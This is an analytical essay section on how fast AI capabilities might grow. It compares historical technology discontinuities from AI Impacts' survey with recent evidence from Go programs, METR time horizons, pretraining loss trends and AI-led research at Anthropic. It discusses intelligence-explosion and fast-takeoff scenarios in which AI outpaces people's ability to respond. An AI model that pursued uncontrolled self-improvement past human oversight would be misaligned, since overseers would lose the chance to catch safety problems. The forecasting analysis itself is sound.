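### Counting jumps in past technologies

The larger survey is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress from sources including social media, a public bounty and image searches for steep graphs. It then looked for data on some of these and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas.

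They expressed the size of each jump in years of earlier progress. If a measure rises from *x*₀ to *x*₁ over *t* years, and had been rising by *g* a year before that, the discontinuity is

(*x*₁ − *x*₀) / *g* − *t*

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a measure that grows by two units a year, then rises from 600 to 800 in five years. That gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so subtracting the five years it took leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. For exponential trends, the researchers compared growth in percentage terms instead. They called a jump moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years and large if it was worth at least 100. A jump was "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend, rather than looking large only because the earlier data were sparse or erratic.

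Sixty-three events produced jumps of at least ten years, but only ten produced jumps that were both large and robust:

| Event | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
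| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | temperature of superconductors | 140 |

Nuclear weapons show how the calculation works. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 times the power of TNT by weight over roughly a thousand years. If those two doublings took from the year 800 to 1942, each took 571 years. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, a further 11.1 doublings, which would have taken about 6,400 years at the old rate. These are round numbers, and AI Impacts' own calculation gives about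 7,000 years. With other assumptions about the earlier trend, the figure is still over 3,000 years.

The result is very different for cost. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, in 2014 dollars. The same explosive energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 to produce, or $111,000 including development. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but it shows no sudden improvement in value for money. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares the cost of killing people, and finds that atomic bombs were roughly competitive with firebombing during the war and about ten times cheaper by 1950, so even on that measure the change took years.

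Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that the jump in explosive power between one generation of weapons and the next is separate from Yudkowsky's example of Fermi's pile, which concerns a change within a single pile. The jump between weapons came mainly from nuclear reactions releasing much more energy than chemical ones.

### What the base rate implies for AI

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts had deliberately looked for promising cases, so it treats this as a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection bias by taking 50 technologies from a list on Wikipedia. He judged that 12 of them (24%) had a big discontinuity, and guessed that about four (8%) would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. His sample is better, but he relied mostly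 on quick reading and personal judgment. These figures also count jumps at any point in a technology's history, whereas the takeoff debate is about a jump near one particular point.

The estimate also depends on whether jumps are counted by years or by their share of progress. Grace found that a trend had a large, robust jump in about 0.1% of years, which makes one seem very unlikely in any given decade. But such jumps produced about 14% of all the progress in the average trend. An estimate of the chance that AI will cross a particular level in a jump should therefore start closer to 14% than to 0.1%, and then be lowered to allow for how AI Impacts chose its cases. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". This weakens the 2018 review, which started from an "extremely low" rate.

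Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress, compared with 0.7 for trends in other measures. The Paris Gun fired a shell 25 miles up when the earlier record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and did little military damage. Grace suspects that such a gun had been possible for some time and that nobody had wanted one. Scores on an AI test that few developers care about could jump in the same way without anything important having happened.

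Important measures can also jump if underlying progress doesn't affect them until it passes a threshold. The Wright brothers' airplane of 1903 was about as fast as the best ocean liners, but it could not fly far. Airplanes steadily gained speed and range, and when they could cross the Atlantic in 1919, they did so at about four times the speed of a ship. Someone could have predicted this jump by following the progress of aircraft, but not from the record for ocean crossings alone. AI could show the same pattern if its skills improved steadily but it could not run a whole research project until the last missing skill was good enough.

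The size of some jumps also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but naval ships had been growing at an accelerating rate. Against a curve that allows for that acceleration, it was only about 11 to 13 years ahead. The same ambiguity would affect a measure of AI ability that was already speeding up before a jump.

The biggest difficulty in applying this evidence to rapid capability gain is that AI Impacts measured jumps against earlier progress, while Yudkowsky measures speed against how fast people can react. If computing power grows fourfold a year, a ten-year jump would be a sudden increase of about a millionfold. A hundredfold increase would be too small for AI Impacts to count, though it might well overwhelm the people who had to respond to it. A commenter on Sempere's post made this point by asking whether progress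 in large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs. The survey's two AI trends, for chess programs and image recognition, contained no jump of more than ten years, but this does not rule out a gain that was too fast for people to respond to.

Progress can also speed up after a jump. In 15 of the 38 trends the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. The highest known temperature for superconductivity had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and after the jump of 1987 it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace called the pattern a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds, people who see a sudden advance in AI should expect the next few advances to come quickly too.

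Bensinger thought that AI's critics should not rely on technology-wide rates. In the 2021 discussion, he compared this to standing in a bookstore and worrying that most stores don't sell books. He argued that general intelligence has already taken over the world once, so somebody building another should study that case, not steam engines and telescopes. Yudkowsky endorsed the comparison. The AI researcher Rohin Shah preferred to start from a chance of about 5% and adjust it for what is special about AI. He would have raised it for nuclear weapons because they used entirely new physics, but he saw no reason to think that general intelligence differs in the same way from what neural networks already do.

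Bensinger is right that the history of bridges and ships reveals little about how powerful a finished AGI would be. It is better evidence about whether a slightly worse version will come first, since inventors in most fields have had to improve on something that already worked. Shah's doubt also concerns whether there will be such a precursor. If AGI is a scaled-up version of today's AI, the record of today's AI should already show how big the steps are.

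## Evidence from AI systems: Go programs, language models and the pace of 2025–2026

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself. After three days of training, it was stronger than any person. It was also simpler than DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo programs because it used one neural network instead of two.

Yudkowsky counted this as evidence against the view of Hanson, who had expected AI to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialized parts from many companies. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he pointed out that a single laboratory had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and produced a better player. In about two years, Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to being far better than them. Yudkowsky concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement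 to get things that look like FOOM", the debaters' nickname for a very fast takeoff by one self-improving AI. He had not predicted this, though, and lost money betting against AlphaGo.

Hanson replied that he had never denied fast progress on single tasks. Computers have long been superhuman at sorting lists, for example. The dispute was about whether one small system could outdo the rest of the world at a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Hanson thought that would take complex combinations of many tools, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more tool. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, big, lumpy innovations that greatly improve a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. AlphaGo Zero's design was arguably one of these, but only for games that a program can play against itself millions of times with a clear winner each time.

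It is also debatable whether progress in Go was a jump or just a steep trend. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional of moderate strength, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. The first win was the bigger surprise. After that win, the estimated chance on the forecasting site Metaculus that a Go program would beat a professional rose from 30% to 90%. Yudkowsky later recalled that expert forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee, but the forecast on Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, was 65% the day before the first game. People who had followed the first match could anticipate the second win. Go progress therefore looks more like a few large steps in quick succession than a single leap.

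Christiano and Yudkowsky were still exchanging examples of this kind in late 2021. Yudkowsky thought EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from very little play, would falsify Christiano's view of modern AI if the reported results were true. Two weeks earlier, he had shared a different result as "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's view. Results on single games are weak evidence for either view, because a narrow measure can jump when somebody finally puts effort into it.

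### Language models

Language models are a better test because their abilities are much broader. Developers first train a neural network to predict text (pretraining), then reward it for good answers (reinforcement learning). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the many other methods in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from prediction. If so, one simple method has produced a great deal of general ability, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to what Hanson expected.

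But these gains came from people buying more hardware, gathering more data and finding better training methods, not from the models improving themselves. Yudkowsky conceded that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than in the picture he had defended against Hanson, but not that takeoff would be gradual. He strongly predicted that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would FOOM. He was less sure that weaker AI would, but did not rule it out. On this view, years of steady progress below that level are not evidence against a later explosion, which makes the view hard to test before an explosion happens.

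The Arbital argument about hardware is easier to test because developers added a lot of it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments that larger training runs and much more reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress in 2025. By August, several companies had trained models with far more computing power than GPT-4 used, but progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

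Better training methods had a more striking effect. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but they scored 127 and 149 on capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. This resembles an algorithmic overhang, since developers got far more out of a base model that was no better. But OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o, with other models in between, so the public saw the gain in stages. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time such "reasoning" models arrived. Those three mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

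### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains its method. METR times skilled professionals on each task, then has the model try it six times. It fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and the "time horizon" is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks near that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

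The horizon was about one hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. An increase from 1 hour to 27 is about 4.75 doublings (log₂ 27). Over 20 months, that is one every 4.2 months, a little slower than the reported rate.

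The two endpoints are not strictly comparable, though, because METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its previous set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. An earlier expansion of the task set made little difference. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models in January, most results stayed within the original margins of error.

| Period | Doubling time | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
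| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | about 210 days | Greenblatt |
| 2024 | about 185 days | Greenblatt |
| 2025, to August | about 135 days | Greenblatt |
| Reported in November 2026 | about 110 days | Kinniment and colleagues |

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the horizon may also not mean equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a small improvement could make a model's horizon jump from 3 minutes to 30. Above 30 minutes, difficulty for AI rises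 much more steadily with the time people take, so this does not explain the rise since March 2025.

A more serious objection is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR also tested models' research judgment by asking them to design new evaluations. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

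### A sharp change in pretraining

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

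If the faster rate lasted for nine months, loss fell by 0.117, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. Subtracting the nine months leaves OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend. This is the most abrupt change in any current measurement, though less than the ten years AI Impacts required for a moderate discontinuity.

The acceleration may have an ordinary cause. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, when the company solved the problem, two years of human research took effect at once, and it could then use a backlog of computing power. gw offers this as the default explanation that others must beat, not as established fact. If it is right, AI did not cause the acceleration, and the pace should fall once the backlog is gone. The episode would still be a real example of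 the hardware and algorithm conditions in the Arbital passage.

Lower loss does not translate directly into greater ability. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers see no break in two broad capability indexes like the one in OpenAI's loss. The researchers tentatively suggest that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

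### AI's share of AI research

Self-improvement has begun in a limited sense. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. AI can also speed up work that people lead, which may explain part of the gap between 1.35 and METR's estimate.

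Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Whether the remaining evidence shows a jump is open to dispute. Plotted for public models only, Anthropic's capability index could show a single step up with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz argues that unreleased models rule this out. Another LessWrong user, dprkay, replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if progress also became 1.63 times as fast afterward.

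Davidson, who worked on models of returns to AI research, took the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he reasons that progress roughly doubled mainly because of extra research labor, without faster growth in computing power. That counts against the strictest version of the claim that computing power limits progress. A shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, when AI supplies far more labor.

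### Acceleration without a jump

Progress can speed up without a discontinuity, as the Epoch Capabilities Index shows. In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, five points equal about four months of progress (5 ÷ 14 = 0.36 years), whereas a ten-year jump would need more than 140 points.

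The lead did not last, either. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, and by November 17 Epoch AI had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Both models top the index in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), but neither did Epoch's own work tasks to the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

Acceleration can still leave people too little time to respond, even if each new model is only slightly better than the last. Suppose a developer needs six months to find and fix a new safety problem. Models improving by 14 points a year would gain 7 points in that time, or 14 if the pace doubled.

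### Which predictions have held up

Christiano can claim that weaker systems came first and were widely useful. AI earned a lot of money and helped with research before it could run research alone. His economic test is still undecided because world output has not yet doubled within four years or within one. Hanson can point out that no project has left the others far behind. However, he underestimated how much one general method could do, and the centuries he suggested in 2017 that human-level AI might take now look far too long.

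Yudkowsky was right that a fairly simple design could become broadly capable without centuries of specialized work on each field. He can also say that most people expected too little progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier questions, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

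These errors are evidence that progress was fast, but not that it came in jumps, since a forecaster can miss a smooth curve by guessing the wrong slope. Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) raised the forecast to over 100 hours. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to the original forecast, although the harder tasks may account for some of the difference.

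### If one ability is missing

A large jump could still happen if AI is already superhuman at most of a job but cannot do one essential part. The part it lacks would hold back everything else, and supplying it would release all the other gains at once. Suppose AI does some research tasks 100 times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their usual speed. If people still do a share *h* of the original work, the overall speed-up is

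1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / 100)

| Share of work left to people | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 74% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 9 times |
| 5% | 17 times |
| 1% | 50 times |
| 0% | 100 times |

An AI that went straight from doing 90% of the research work to doing all of it would make research eleven times faster in one step, even if it gained only a single skill. If the remaining share shrank from 10% to 5% and then 1%, people would see the speed-up grow. The argument for a jump therefore depends on AI gaining the missing ability all at once. Given METR's results, that ability could plausibly be judgment about which research to pursue, but people have this judgment to varying degrees, and AI could also improve at it gradually.

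Cotra describes a sharper threshold, at which AI might become able to handle projects of any length. A project that takes a person years may consist of many tasks that each take a few weeks. Once AI can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some copies could divide up a project while others carried out the parts. If the length of task AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, it would rise from 27 hours to 80 in less than six months, though only at a 50% success rate. Cotra thinks dividing up projects this way probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. It could still work for many software projects.

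The arrival of reasoning models is the closest precedent for a sudden jump in ability. Reinforcement learning gave them an ability that earlier language models mostly lacked. Their scores rose steeply, but over several releases and mainly in fields with checkable answers. A new method could produce a more abrupt gain if it worked on all kinds of tasks and a company applied it to its strongest model from the start. The company's own staff would probably notice first, because AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them.
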